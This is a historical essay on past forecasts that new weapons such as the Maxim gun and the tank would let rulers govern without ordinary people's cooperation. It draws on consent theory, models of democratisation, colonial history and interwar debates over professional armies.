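# Past predictions that technology would make ordinary people politically dispensable

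## Why rulers have needed ordinary people, and how to score forecasts that they would not

Since the late nineteenth century, writers have repeatedly forecast that some new technology would let rulers govern without the cooperation of ordinary people, who would then lose whatever political say they had. The technology varies (the machine gun, the tank, the bomber, the atomic bomb, the computer, the drone), and some forecasters welcomed the prospect, but the reasoning is nearly always the same. It holds that rulers put up with demands from ordinary people because they need something from them, and can stop listening once that need ends. People are politically dispensable when their refusal to fight, work, pay or obey does the ruler no significant harm.

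### What people can withhold

A source of leverage is a contribution that rulers need and that people can withhold. Five of them turn up in the forecasts.

- Military service. Acemoglu and Robinson (2000), in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, trace Germany's parliamentary republic of 1919 to the threat of revolution that followed the collapse of its armies on the Western Front the year before.
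- Labour. After the Black Death, on one well-known account that Klein and Ogilvie (2018), in *Labour scarcity and labour coercion*, summarise, peasants in western Europe could leave for vacant farms and town workshops, and serfdom there declined.
- Taxes. Charles I of England ruled without Parliament for eleven years, until a war with the Scots in 1640 left him short of money that only Parliament would vote.
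- Staffing the state. Wolfgang Kapp's coup in Berlin in March 1920 lasted only days, partly because senior civil servants would not take his orders.
- Obedience. In 1930 Indians by the thousand made their own salt in defiance of the British monopoly, and the viceroy, having jailed Gandhi, was negotiating with him the next year.

The categories overlap. A conscript sent to break a strike is both doing military service and staffing the state, and his officers are counting on his obedience.

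### Why being needed should bring power

Stanislav Andreski's theory of military participation ties social equality to the share of a population serving in the military, and it covers only soldiers. Three other theories are broader.

The oldest is consent theory, the view that a ruler's power consists of other people's cooperation. In his sixteenth-century French essay *The Discourse of Voluntary Servitude*, which a modern translator titled *Anti-Dictator*, La Boétie asked how a million people come to serve one man, and often an unimpressive one. The tyrant has "only two eyes, only two hands, only one body", so his subjects must be supplying the eyes that spy on them and the arms that beat them. La Boétie concluded that they don't need to attack him. If they stop supporting him, he will fall like a colossus without its pedestal. In the last part of the essay, La Boétie argues that a tyrant's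 safety depends on a chain of subordinates, each with something to gain from the one above, rather than on armed guards.

In *On Violence*, the political theorist Hannah Arendt (1969) distinguished power from violence. Power comes from people acting together and depends on their numbers, while violence depends on weapons. Governments have always been far better armed than crowds, so she thought further improvements in weapons made hardly any difference. The state's superiority lasts only as long as soldiers and police are willing to use their weapons. When they refuse, the weapons change hands, as happened within a few hours in the Hungarian revolution. She was answering theorists who had claimed since the start of the century that modern arms were making revolution less and less likely. The one exception she allowed was robot soldiers, which would replace the people who might refuse and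 could conceivably let one man destroy whomever he pleased by pushing a button.

That exception matters for every forecast, because most of the technologies in question multiply what obedient soldiers or workers can do but still need people to obey. But Arendt did not believe that refusing to obey always works. She wrote that Gandhi's campaign would have ended in "massacre and submission" against Stalin's Russia or Hitler's Germany.

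Sharp (1990), in *The Role of Power in Nonviolent Struggle*, made consent theory more practical. He listed six things that a ruler draws on (authority, people, skills, habits and beliefs, material resources, and the means of punishment) and argued that each depends on cooperation. Workers can halt the economy, officials can refuse instructions, and soldiers can shirk or mutiny. He also held that more detailed control takes more helpers, which contradicts any forecast in which technology makes control total. But he argued that people without organisations of their own can seldom resist, because a ruler can deal with them one by one.

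Martin (1989), in *Gene Sharp's Theory of Power*, was sympathetic to this picture but found it too simple even with that condition. Skill, wages, gender and ethnicity divide a workforce, and a company can typically replace workers who walk out. Whether a community can hold out also depends on its technology, for instance on whether it can feed itself without outside help. I think the point about replacing workers is the most damaging of these for consent theory, because a ruler can badly need labour without needing any particular labourer.

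Consent theory accounts for a ruler's dependence, but not for why the dependence should ever harden into rights that outlast a crisis. Acemoglu and Robinson offer an answer in a formal model. A rich elite governs a poor majority that can revolt at any time. A revolt always succeeds, but it destroys part of the country's capital, and how much it destroys varies. In quiet periods it would destroy everything, so nobody revolts. With probability $q$ in any period, enough would survive to make revolt worthwhile, and the elite must then either pay the poor off or give them the vote. The trouble with paying them off is that everyone knows the payments will stop when quiet returns. At best, without the vote, a poor person ends up worse off than under democracy by

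$$\frac{\beta(1-q)(A-B)(H-h_p)}{1-\beta}$$

Here $(A-B)(H-h_p)$ is the net transfer a poor person receives in one period at the highest tax rate the elite can levy before everyone shifts into untaxed home production. The factor $1-q$ is the chance that the next period is quiet and brings no transfers, and $\beta$ is the weight people put on next period's income relative to this one's. When $q$ is small, the gap is wide, poor people cannot believe the promise of transfers, and only giving them the vote prevents revolt.

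When $q$ is large the gap nearly closes, so a population that can threaten revolt all the time may get welfare payments but no effective vote. Acemoglu and Robinson suggest that this is why imperial Germany, with by far the largest left-wing party in Europe, built a welfare state before it had a working democracy, while Britain extended the franchise in 1832, 1867 and 1884. In the model, a weapon that made revolt hopeless would turn every period into a quiet one, and the elite would have no reason to offer either votes or money.

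The history fits the model reasonably well, but it also fits other explanations. Democratic Audit's *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation* points to the reforms in Denmark, Luxembourg, Belgium and the Netherlands that followed the revolutions of 1848 in France and parts of Germany. Acemoglu and Robinson discuss three rival explanations: a change in the elite's values, competition for supporters between factions of the elite, and pressure from the middle class. They accept that all three probably contributed, especially to votes for women, and they call the American evidence more mixed.

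In selectorate theory, the selectorate is everyone with an institutional say in choosing the leader, and the winning coalition is the smallest set of people whose support the leader needs to stay in power (Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues 2002, *Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders*). Suppose a leader has $1,000, which could buy a public good worth $20 to each person in the country. If she needs ten supporters, she can give each of them $100 in private favours, which they will prefer to the public good. If she needs a hundred, she can give each only $10, and they will prefer the public good. At fifty supporters, the two are worth the same. Loyalty depends on the size of the coalition relative to the selectorate. Where the coalition is small and the selectorate large, a supporter who defects to a challenger runs a high risk of being left out of the challenger's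 coalition later, so the leader can keep him loyal with smaller rewards.

The theory implies that if a technology let a leader stay in power with fewer supporters, spending would shift away from the public, even if nobody's formal rights changed. It predicts the direction of this shift better than its size. *Power Tool or Dull Blade?*, a review of the theory's use on autocracies, doubts whether the selectorate and the winning coalition are useful concepts where formal institutions do not govern the succession, and finds the measurement of their sizes flawed.

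### The objection from slavery

Slave owners needed their slaves, but this did the slaves little good. *The Economics of Labor Coercion* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky 2011) starts from the fact that for most of history, force or the threat of it was what got people to work. In its model, an employer can invest in "guns", which stand for every means of coercion from armed guards to the confiscation of identity papers. A worker who could get $u$ by leaving gets only $u-g$ once the employer has acquired $g$ guns, so he accepts terms he would otherwise reject. Guns are worth most to an employer who wants a lot of effort, so a higher demand for labour brings more coercion. A shortage of workers makes coercion more profitable by raising the price of what they produce, but harder by raising what they could earn elsewhere.

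After the Black Death, serfdom declined in western Europe and intensified in the east. Klein and Ogilvie tested the effect of labour scarcity in the east on 11,670 serf villages in eighteenth-century Bohemia, controlling for other influences. Villages with more land per household, where labour was scarcer, owed their lords more forced labour. In most villages, 10 per cent more land per household went with roughly 2 to 3.4 per cent more labour by hand and 5 to 10 per cent more labour with draught animals. Towns, which might have offered serfs a way out, had almost no effect because they were few and weak. Lords eased their demands only where labour was extremely scarce, granting temporary relief to villages that the Thirty Years War had emptied.

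So ordinary people have leverage only if rulers need them and they are able to refuse, which takes somewhere else to go, an organisation, or soldiers who will not shoot. This objection weakens the forecasts in two ways. A technology might take away people's power by making refusal harder, even if rulers need them as much as ever. And a fall in need might make people's lives easier, since in Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model weaker demand for labour means less coercion.

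### How to score a forecast

Scoring a forecast only requires asking whether the technology did what the forecaster claimed, whether rulers came to need the contribution less, and whether people lost political power as a result. A forecast is a hit if rulers needed the contribution less and people lost power because of it. It is a partial hit if the need fell but people kept much or all of their power. It is a miss if the need did not fall, however well the technology worked. A forecast of dispensability therefore gets no credit when a government represses its people but still depends on their work.

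Whether the technology worked does not determine a forecast's score, but it separates two kinds of miss. A forecast misses if the weapon never worked as advertised, and also if it worked perfectly but armies stayed as large as before. Better engineering might rescue the forecast in the first case, but not in the second if rulers had other reasons to want large armies. Each forecast is scored on the need the forecaster named. If a state cuts conscription and raises taxes, a forecast that it would need fewer soldiers is correct, even if the state depends on the same people as much as before.

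A warning may prevent what it foretells, which makes forecasts harder to score. Acemoglu and Robinson record that when Earl Grey, the British prime minister, introduced electoral reform in 1831, he said its aim was "to prevent the necessity of revolution". The reform passed and no revolution came, but that does not show he was wrong to fear one. A forecast that people will become dispensable could fail for the same reason, if it alarmed its readers into organising or passing laws to prevent it. But anyone whose forecast failed can make this excuse, so it should be accepted only where people in a position to act took up the warning and did something that plausibly changed the outcome.

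Forecasts without a date have a different defect, because a defender can always say that they have not come true yet. Arendt (1969), in the essay *Reflections on Violence*, repeated a forecast that robot soldiers would replace human ones "within a very few years". That deadline passed decades ago, so the forecast failed, but without the deadline it could still be defended. A forecast with a date should be scored by that date. For one without a date, it is fair to use events up to 2026, treat a miss as provisional, and ask whether rulers' need for ordinary people has at least moved in the predicted direction. Forecasts about general-purpose AI are too recent to score even this way, which leaves the older ones, beginning with the machine gun in the colonies.

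## Machine guns and the expectation of lasting colonial rule by small European forces

Hilaire Belloc's comic poem *The Modern Traveller* (1898) follows a bogus expedition through Africa. When the expedition's own followers mutiny, one of its leaders, Captain Blood, murmurs, "Whatever happens, we have got / The Maxim Gun, and they have not." Belloc was making fun of men like Blood, though people now tend to repeat the couplet as a sincere boast of the imperial age. Blood's party shoots and hangs a few of the mutineers, then has to carry on with the rest.

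Hiram Maxim, an American-born inventor working in London, built his machine gun in 1884. It used the recoil of each shot to load and fire the next, so a small crew could fire several hundred rounds a minute. Over the next thirty years European states took almost all of Africa.

British officials expected colonial rule to last. James Fitzjames Stephen, a judge who had sat on the viceroy's council in India, wrote to *The Times* in 1883 that British government there was "founded, not on consent, but on conquest". Frederick Lugard, who conquered northern Nigeria and later governed the whole country, wrote in *The Dual Mandate* (1922) that complete independence was "not as yet visible on the horizon of time". Lord Birkenhead, the secretary of state for India, told the House of Lords in 1925 that he could foresee no moment when Britain might safely give up its trust in India. In 1938 the colonial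 secretary, Malcolm MacDonald, told the Commons that self-government might take some colonies "generations, or even centuries".

None of these statements is about machine guns. The last three men argued mainly that the governed were not ready. But anyone debating when Britain ought to leave assumed that it could stay until then, probably in large part because of its superior weapons. Many people therefore held the forecast that a few Europeans with modern weapons could rule very large populations for as long as they liked, with or without consent, though none of them set it out in full.

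### What soldiers claimed for the gun

Professional soldiers were more guarded about machine guns than the poem's Captain Blood. The British officer Charles Callwell published *Small Wars* in 1896, and the army used it as an official textbook. In its chapter on machine guns, he warned that until recently nobody could depend on them at a critical moment. They had jammed against the Zulus at Ulundi, the Ethiopians at Dogali, and the Mahdists of Sudan at Abu Klea and Tofrek. He thought an unreliable gun was worse than none, because soldiers relied on it to defend positions it could not hold.

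Maxims were better than earlier machine guns, and Callwell praised their work in East Africa, in Matabeleland (now in Zimbabwe) and on India's North-West Frontier. They did best against a massed rush over open ground. Before the battle of the Atbara in Sudan in 1898, four machine guns fired 4,000 rounds and stopped Mahdist horsemen from completing a charge. Callwell wrote that a working machine gun would not shoot wildly, as infantrymen might in the excitement.

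In hills, however, the gun was poor at picking off individuals, and sending it forward with small parties was dangerous. In the bush, its crew had no clear target and were easy to hit. On the Shangani river in Matabeleland, troops in a bad position had to stay there for a while because moving would have put their machine guns out of action. Callwell was therefore making a tactical claim that the gun was decisive if the enemy attacked it in a crowd, which the enemy could avoid doing.

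### Omdurman

The Mahdists had expelled Egypt's government from most of Sudan in the 1880s. On 2 September 1898, at Omdurman, across the Nile from Khartoum, their ruler, the Khalifa, sent about 50,000 men over an open plain against an army under Herbert Kitchener. In *The River War*, Winston Churchill, who fought there as a cavalry officer, put Kitchener's army at 8,200 British soldiers and 17,600 Egyptian and Sudanese ones. They had 20 Maxims on land, 24 on gunboats, and 80 artillery pieces.

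Roughly 10,800 Mahdists died. Kitchener's army had 48 dead and 382 wounded, so more than 200 Mahdists died for each man it lost. Nobody could say how many the Maxims killed, because the artillery opened fire at nearly 3,000 yards and thousands of riflemen joined in as the Mahdists came closer. Nearly half of Kitchener's dead belonged to one cavalry regiment, the 21st Lancers, which charged with lances into a hidden mass of Mahdist infantry.

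Omdurman is the best evidence for the forecast, but more than two-thirds of Kitchener's soldiers there were Egyptian or Sudanese. When the Khalifa's reserves attacked his marching army later in the morning, the brigade that faced the heaviest fighting consisted mainly of Sudanese battalions.

The obedience of Sudanese soldiers remained a problem for the British after the conquest. Britain governed Sudan, nominally together with Egypt, until 1956, through a political service that recruited only about 400 men in total. In November 1924 part of a Sudanese battalion mutinied in Khartoum, and the government needed British troops and artillery to suppress the mutiny. It then rebuilt the local army without Egyptian units or officers but still relied on Sudanese soldiers.

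### The people who staffed the empire

The same dependence existed on a larger scale in India. The census of 1901 counted about 294 million people. Britain kept roughly 75,000 British soldiers there, about one for every 4,000 inhabitants, alongside some 150,000 Indian soldiers. The Indian Civil Service, which supplied the senior administrators, had about a thousand members, most of them British. Below them, Indians did nearly all the policing, record-keeping and tax collection, and Indian princes governed more than 60 million people on Britain's behalf. Indian taxpayers paid for all of this, including the British regiments.

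After the rebellion of 1857, which began among Indian soldiers, the British guarded against another by setting a rough ratio of one British soldier to two Indian ones and keeping most of the artillery in British hands. If they had thought that firepower made Indian soldiers unnecessary, they would have dismissed them.

Lugard captured the northern Nigerian cities of Kano and Sokoto in 1903 with about a thousand men, nearly all Africans, and a few Maxim guns. He left the emirs in office to tax and judge their subjects under British supervision. By the 1930s Britain had around 400 administrators in Nigeria for about 20 million people.

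The political scientist Paul MacDonald, in *Networks of Domination* (2014), compared British conquests in India, southern Africa and Nigeria to ask why some succeeded so much more easily than others. He argues that conquest goes well when the invader already has social ties, such as trade or diplomatic ones, to people who might help, and when the local elite is too divided to resist together. Through these ties, the invader learns whom to approach and can make promises that people believe. When the elite is divided, a ruler's rivals may see the foreigners as useful allies. MacDonald looks for ties that existed before the fighting. This matters because every successful conquest has collaborators somewhere, so inferring collaboration from success would be circular.

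His argument still leaves a role for weapons, since a chief deciding whether to join the British would have noticed who won battles. Firepower could defeat an army in a morning and persuade other rulers to come to terms, but the conqueror then needed those rulers, their clerks and their soldiers every day for as long as he stayed.

These people had leverage individually, and used it to get pay, land or office, but they seldom had it as a group. A Sikh soldier and a Bengali clerk had little reason to withdraw their services at the same time, and a British officer could usually replace either of them. This resembles La Boétie's chain of subordinates, except that the people at the top were foreigners and therefore easier to turn against.

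### Seeley, Tolstoy and Gandhi

Some writers of the period took this into account in their forecasts. J. R. Seeley, a Cambridge historian who supported the empire, pointed out in *The Expansion of England* (1883) that about four in five soldiers in the armies with which the East India Company conquered India were Indian. He argued that India had in effect conquered herself, because there was no Indian nation for a foreign power to overcome. If a feeling of common nationality taught Indians that it was "shameful to assist" the foreigner "in maintaining his dominion", he predicted, the empire would end almost from that day, even without an uprising. Britain could not rule India as a conqueror, he thought, because the attempt would ruin it financially.

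Leo Tolstoy, who opposed colonial rule, made the same comparison of numbers. In *A Letter to a Hindu*, written in 1908 to an Indian revolutionary who favoured force, he asked how 30,000 ordinary men could have subdued 200 million. He answered that Indians had enslaved themselves, and he advised them to stop taking part in the violence of courts, tax collection and soldiering. Gandhi, then a lawyer in South Africa, translated the letter into Gujarati and published it.

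Gandhi's *Hind Swaraj* (1909) contradicts Stephen almost word for word. "The English have not taken India; we have given it to them," he wrote, and he called the sword "entirely useless for holding India". He thought Indians kept the English there because they liked English commerce and used English courts, and that the English could govern only as long as Indians chose to be governed.

Later events supported what the three men said about dependence, but gave less support to their view of how easily it would end. In the First World War Britain recruited more than a million Indians, and in August 1917, with the war still undecided, it promised India the gradual development of responsible government. France, which took about 170,000 soldiers from West Africa, also had to bargain. In 1916 Blaise Diagne, the Senegalese deputy in the French parliament, secured a law confirming French citizenship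 for the inhabitants of Senegal's four oldest colonial towns, in a deal that tied citizenship to military service.

At Amritsar in April 1919, General Reginald Dyer ordered fifty Gurkha and Indian soldiers to fire their rifles on a trapped crowd, and they killed 379 people by the official count. He had also brought two armoured cars with machine guns, but the lane leading there was too narrow for them. At Peshawar in April 1930, two platoons of Garhwali soldiers refused to move against a crowd, and the British left the city for more than a week. The weapons were at least as good in 1930 as in 1919, but these soldiers would not obey. This illustrates Arendt's point that violence depends on power, because weapons are of no use to a government when the people holding them stop obeying it.

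Refusals on this scale were rare, though. When Gandhi's Congress party launched the Quit India movement in 1942, the government jailed its leaders and crushed the revolt within months, and most Indian soldiers and police obeyed orders. About 2.5 million Indians volunteered for the army during the Second World War. Helping the foreigner never became as shameful as Seeley had imagined, but Britain could no longer count on Indians to do it, above all after a mutiny in early 1946 spread to perhaps 20,000 sailors of the Royal Indian Navy. Britain was by then exhausted and in debt to India, and it left in 1947. Historians still disagree about the relative importance of the mutiny and the debt, but both were kinds of dependence on Indians. Armed force, mostly in Indian hands, had kept Britain in power for ninety years after 1857, so Gandhi was wrong to call the sword useless.

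### Rifles on the other side

Belloc's couplet also relied on the claim that "they have not", which was already out of date in places by 1898. At Adwa in March 1896, the Ethiopian emperor Menelik II's force of perhaps 100,000 destroyed an Italian army of under 18,000 men, many of them Eritrean recruits. Most of Menelik's soldiers carried rifles, some of which Italy had supplied.

On the North-West Frontier in 1897, the Afridis fought the British from their hills with modern Lee-Metford rifles, the same type the British infantry carried. In the index to *Small Wars*, Callwell wrote that these weapons had changed the theory of outposts, because a camp now had to post its pickets much further out to keep marksmen away. European governments had agreed in 1890 to restrict arms sales across much of Africa, but rifles were small and durable, and traders found buyers for them. Orwell later argued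 more generally that cheap and simple weapons favour the common people.

Captured guns strengthened resistance to colonial armies as much as purchased ones did. In 1921 the Berbers of the Rif mountains in northern Morocco overran the Spanish army around Annual, killed some thousands of soldiers and took thousands of rifles along with machine guns and artillery. Spain and France needed a joint campaign with several hundred thousand men to defeat them by 1926. The Boers of southern Africa had bought Maxims before their war with Britain began in 1899, and by 1902 Britain had been forced to send around 450,000 troops to subdue their two small republics. Small European forces were enough in wars where the other side had poor weapons or chose to fight in the open.

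### Insurgencies since 1800

Judging whether such cases are typical requires data on many wars. *Rage against the Machines* (Lyall and Wilson 2009) covers 286 insurgencies fought between 1800 and 2005. Each war caused at least 1,000 battle deaths, with at least 100 casualties on each side, and the rebels fought as guerrillas, avoiding open battle and seeking support among civilians. Lyall and Wilson count a war as a government win if the government ended it without political concessions, a draw if the government met some of the rebels' demands, and a loss if it met nearly all of them.

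Great Powers won about 81 per cent of these wars before the First World War and 40 per cent afterwards. Other states' win rate fell from 80 per cent to 33 per cent. These percentages count draws as failures, and many of the later failures were compromises. The nineteenth-century record is incomplete, but the missing cases are probably rebellions that governments wiped out, so including them would make the drop steeper.

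Governments did best between 1850 and 1875, before Maxim had built his gun, so the gun cannot explain their run of victories.

Lyall and Wilson attribute the later decline to vehicles. Until the First World War, armies got most of their supplies from the surrounding population by buying, requisitioning or looting. This was often brutal, but through daily contact soldiers learned local languages and quarrels and found out who might inform, so they could punish selectively. Tanks and trucks need fuel and spare parts that villages cannot supply, and they tie up men as crews and mechanics. A mechanized army therefore retreats to large bases and drives past the people it is trying to sort into rebels and bystanders. Because it no longer gets its food from them, it loses its main chance to gather the information it still needs, which Lyall and Wilson call "information starvation".

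To test this, they measured the number of soldiers per armoured vehicle in each army the year before its war. Between 1918 and 2005, moving from the least to the most mechanized quarter of armies cut the expected chance of a government victory by about half, although the margin of error runs from 7 to 89 per cent. Aid and sanctuary from abroad helped rebels more than government mechanization did. The link between mechanization and fewer government victories held when they compared wars within the same decade, so changes over time are less likely to explain it. National power, measured by population, industry and military strength, was associated with victory before 1918 but had no significant relationship with it afterwards.

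They also compared two American divisions in northern Iraq in 2003 and 2004. The 4th Infantry Division had one armoured vehicle for every ten soldiers and patrolled mostly from its vehicles. The lightly equipped 101st patrolled on foot. Weekly tips to the 101st rose from none in May 2003 to about 370 in January 2004. The 101st arrested 11 people a day, compared with the 4th's 33, and faced far fewer attacks. But its closer contact with the population came with more deaths, 84 soldiers to the 4th's 34.

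The comparison of the two divisions in Iraq is weaker evidence than the statistics. The 4th Infantry Division's area included Saddam Hussein's home town, while the 101st Airborne Division's had a large Kurdish population that had mostly welcomed the invasion. Wilson had also been the 101st's chief of plans. He and Lyall call the case suggestive, and it is probably no more than that.

MacDonald (2013), in *Retribution Must Succeed Rebellion*, rejects explanations based on how armies are built, such as Lyall and Wilson's. Colonial insurgencies fought after 1918 were significantly more likely to end in the government's defeat, and he suspects that the reason is political. According to a summary by START, a research centre at the University of Maryland, he argues that colonial rule lost the legitimacy it had once drawn from agreements between the colonial powers and from international legal standards.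 Lyall and Wilson's own results are consistent with this. Being a foreign occupier made no detectable difference to a government's chances before 1918, but cut them by about 59 per cent afterwards.

Van Wie, a US Army infantry officer, disputes the mechanism. He and Jacob Walden studied American and British units in Iraq from 2004 to 2008 and found that mechanized units caused fewer civilian casualties than units on foot. They suggest that crews behind armour can take time to identify a target, whereas exposed soldiers shoot back at once. In Ramadi in 2006 and 2007, an armoured brigade cleared the city with tanks, then set up twelve outposts and sent more men out on foot, and violence fell steadily. Van Wie concludes that how commanders use their forces matters more than how many vehicles they have. That is a fair correction, but it doesn't restore the old forecast of lasting rule by small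 forces, because even the armoured brigade eventually needed foot patrols, Iraqi forces and local informants.

This evidence is more about the weapons that followed the Maxim gun than about the Maxim itself, because Lyall and Wilson counted tanks and armoured cars but not machine guns. The history of who served in colonial armies is better evidence about the Maxim.

### The score

The forecast was wrong about what rulers needed. Machine guns did not reduce the number of local soldiers, police, clerks and chiefs that colonial rule required, and demand for colonial soldiers rose enormously in both world wars. The officials were also wrong about how long colonial rule would last. India became independent 22 years after Birkenhead's speech, and Britain had given up nearly all of its African colonies within thirty years of Malcolm MacDonald's.

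The expectation that small European forces with machine guns could secure lasting colonial rule was wrong, but it seemed right for a long time. From the 1880s until at least the First World War, small forces with modern weapons did defeat much larger ones, and conquered peoples did lose political power as a result. Colonial rule then lasted sixty years or more across much of Africa. The weapons made it more dangerous to refuse that rule, especially for armed kingdoms that fought in the open, but colonial governments still needed the cooperation of the people they ruled. The guns already worked well, and better ones would not have made the forecast correct. Some governments turned to other machines, including the aircraft Britain used to police Iraq in the 1920s.

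## Small tank armies in place of the citizen army, 1919–1945

In Europe the machine gun raised the demand for soldiers. From 1914 to 1918 men in trenches could stop almost any attack, so governments kept sending more men, and about 65 million served. This was the height of the mass army, a force of hundreds of thousands or millions that a state raises from a broad part of its population, usually by conscription. French republicans had believed since the Revolution in the nation in arms, the idea that all able citizens owe military service, and many thought an army of citizens would never let a general use it against the republic.

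After the First World War, several officers argued that the tank would make citizen armies obsolete. It could cross ground under machine-gun fire and needed only a few men to drive it and fire its weapons.

### What the officers proposed

In 1918 J. F. C. Fuller, the senior staff officer of Britain's Tank Corps, proposed an attack in which several thousand tanks would break the German line and the fastest would drive on to the headquarters behind it. He reasoned that an army without commanders would collapse, so most of its soldiers would not have to be killed. In *On Future Warfare* (1928) he predicted that the army of 1946 would have 60,000 officers and men and 2,000 fighting machines. He thought massed infantry did little except give machine guns more targets.

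Hans von Seeckt commanded the German army from 1920 to 1926, when the Treaty of Versailles limited it to 100,000 volunteers and no tanks. Ordinary soldiers signed on for twelve years. According to *Future Wars*, a newspaper report on his book *Thoughts of a Soldier* (1929), he came to think the Allies had given Germany the basis of the ideal army, small and highly mobile, with plenty of cavalry. In a passage quoted by the history site Weapons and Warfare, he wrote that a mass "becomes immobile" and "cannot win victories", and can only crush the enemy by its weight. He still wanted other young men to get short compulsory training, so that they could defend the country and replace losses while the professionals attacked.

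Basil Liddell Hart, a former infantry captain who became Britain's best-known military journalist, included a chapter on "New Model" armies in *Paris or The Future of War* (1925). He wanted tanks and aircraft to break the enemy's will to fight instead of grinding down its army, and he later blamed the Prussian theorist Clausewitz for the excessive faith in large numbers of troops. He was less exact than Fuller about how large an army should be. Britain had gone back to a volunteer army in 1920, so he asked how a small force could do more. In 1927 a reviewer of one of his books wrote in The Spectator that the British should "multiply their mass by their velocity".

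An article for the U.S. Naval Institute (1934) defined force as mass times velocity times fire power. By this formula, an army that moves ten times as fast can do the same work with a tenth of the men. Mass times velocity is momentum, not force, but the larger mistake is military, because a column that moves ten times as fast can reach ten times as many places but can't be in all of them at once.

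Charles de Gaulle, then a little-known French major, gave the fullest argument for professionals. De Gaulle (1933) wrote that infantry and cavalry now used fifteen kinds of weapon, and the artillery 68 models of gun. A machine gun was terrible if aimed well but useless if aimed badly, so he argued that every improvement in weapons made the soldier's skill matter more. Tanks carried from three to fifteen men at up to 30 kilometres an hour, and he thought only selected, long-serving crews could get the best out of them. He believed machines were restoring the importance that the quality of troops had lost to numbers.

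France also had special reason to hurry, because it had far fewer young men than Germany, its conscript army took weeks to assemble, and the easiest invasion route ran through Belgium, where France had no fortresses to match those further south. In *Vers l'armée de métier* ("Towards the Professional Army", May 1934), de Gaulle asked for six armoured divisions with 100,000 men on long contracts, which he and his allies later set at six years. The force would have 3,000 tanks, according to Weapons and Warfare, and twice the firepower of the whole French army of 1914, according to Connors (1977), in *Paul Reynaud and French National Defense, 1933-1939*.

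In the article, de Gaulle called the conscript army the main element of French defence and proposed the professionals as an addition to it, without abolishing conscription. His forecast was therefore much narrower than Fuller's.

### Spengler's Caesars

All four men claimed that a small force with good machines could beat a large one without them. That does not by itself imply that ordinary men will lose political power once states stop needing them as soldiers, and the officers disagreed about politics. Fuller joined the British Union of Fascists in 1934. Liddell Hart opposed conscription in 1939 because he thought compulsion would damage the freedom Britain meant to defend, so he expected citizens to gain from a smaller army.

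The German writer Oswald Spengler predicted both smaller armies and the end of parliamentary government. "From millions we shall revert to hundreds of thousands," he wrote in *The Decline of the West* (Spengler, 1922), as volunteers who wanted war replaced the permanent armies of his day. Within two generations, these soldiers would impose their will on everyone who preferred comfort. Strongmen, whom he called Caesars, would replace parliamentary government, and the masses would accept their victory "with resignation" and obey.

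Spengler's reasoning was based on a theory of history and had little to do with weapons. He believed that all civilisations passed through the same phases, and that the West was entering the one in which Rome had gone from republic to emperors. In Rome, long-service soldiers had looked to their generals for land and pay, and the generals had used them against the state. The analogy at least identifies a mechanism, since a ruler who needs only a small body of well-paid soldiers has to keep them happy, as selectorate theory would also predict. But Spengler did not explain why a small army would be enough for modern governments.

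### Blum against the professional army

In France the political claim became a parliamentary dispute. Three months before de Gaulle's book came out, right-wing leagues hostile to parliament had rioted on the Place de la Concorde, opposite the Chamber of Deputies. De Gaulle wanted an elite armoured force, and he wrote that it would take a strong man to create it. Much of his publicity appeared in *L'Écho de Paris*, a nationalist Catholic newspaper whose editor, André Pironneau, signed some forty articles that de Gaulle had written. The articles, republished as de Gaulle and Pironneau's *Quarante articles*, called for the government to impose the new force on reluctant generals.

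The historian Éric Anceau writes that reviewers on the right and in the centre liked the book, but the left attacked it for undermining the nation in arms. Léon Blum, the Socialist leader, warned the Chamber against an elite motorised corps "ready for any adventure", and said de Gaulle had copied the idea from the German army. Blum trusted the people to rise against an invader, as they had in 1793. Maurice Thorez, the Communist leader, said in March 1935 that the high command meant to use a professional army against the workers.

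The left worried about what soldiers would do if ordered to act against the public. Conscripts are less reliable for repression, though only somewhat, because after a year or two in uniform they go home to the people they might have had to shoot. French conscripts fired on a May Day crowd at Fourmies in 1891 and killed nine people. But in 1907 about 500 men of the 17th Infantry Regiment, many from wine-growing families, mutinied rather than help suppress protesting winegrowers.

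Paul Reynaud, a former finance minister from the centre-right, put de Gaulle's case to the Chamber. He denied that the corps would be a separate army, describing it as the iron head of a spear and the conscript army as the shaft. He also answered Blum on foreign policy, arguing that an army that could only wait behind its own fortifications would leave France unable to keep its promises to help Belgium, Czechoslovakia and Poland. He added that a country could not ask London for help and refuse it to Prague or Brussels. In a pamphlet for the 1936 election he called the corps the best means of preserving democracy.

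De Gaulle was less reassuring in private. On 28 January 1935, according to Connors, he wrote to Reynaud that the corps would be the best force for dealing with disorder in France, whether from the right-wing leagues or the left's new Popular Front alliance. He thought professionals could be trusted, but he doubted the National Guard, because some of its men had taken part in the riots of February 1934, and he thought colonial soldiers were losing their devotion to France. In September 1936 he made a similar case to a leading politician, Camille Chautemps, and extended it to North Africa.

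The letter shows that de Gaulle agreed with Blum on the essential point, that career soldiers would be more likely than others to obey orders against civilians. It does not prove that he planned a coup, and he named threats from both sides. He also had trouble finding men who met his standard. In May 1935 he proposed to take 15,000 of the first 98,000 recruits from the National Guard and 18,000 from colonial troops, the two groups whose loyalty he had questioned in January.

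In a 1937 book, Reynaud argued that the Spanish Civil War had proved the value of elite troops, since General Franco had conquered half of Spain with 30,000 professionals. But Franco was using them to overthrow an elected republican government, and he could not finish the war with them. By 1939 he commanded roughly a million men, mostly conscripts.

The Chamber's army committee rejected Reynaud's proposal in 1935. Many generals also disliked it because they thought it would split the army in two. France lengthened conscription instead, requiring men called up that October to serve two years, as the Ashburton Guardian's *French Forces* (1935) reported. Blum's opposition was not simply pacifism. When he became prime minister in 1936, his government approved a rearmament programme 40 per cent larger than the general staff had requested, according to Chemins de mémoire, a French government history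 site.

Events in Algeria later gave Blum's argument some support. In April 1961 four generals seized Algiers with regiments of professional paratroopers, hoping to stop President de Gaulle from giving up the colony. De Gaulle, who had once recommended professional soldiers for their reliability, went on the radio and forbade French soldiers to obey the generals. Many conscripts heard him on their transistor radios and refused to cooperate. Their refusal and the loyalty of much of the officer corps helped end the revolt within days.

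### How many people the war took

Germany abandoned Seeckt's small army as soon as it could, but kept the tanks. It brought back conscription in March 1935, and by the end of that year it had 24 infantry divisions, two cavalry and three mechanized, according to *The French Army in 1936* (2018), a blog's reprint of an article from the time. The Second World War took more soldiers than the First. Estimates vary with who is counted, but these are the usual ones, in millions of people who served.

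| Country | 1914–18 | 1939–45 |
|---|---|---|
| Russia, then the Soviet Union | 12–15 | about 34 |
| Germany | 13 | 17–18 |
| United States | 4.7 | 16 |
| Britain | about 6 | 5.9 |
| France | about 8 | about 5, in 1939–40 |

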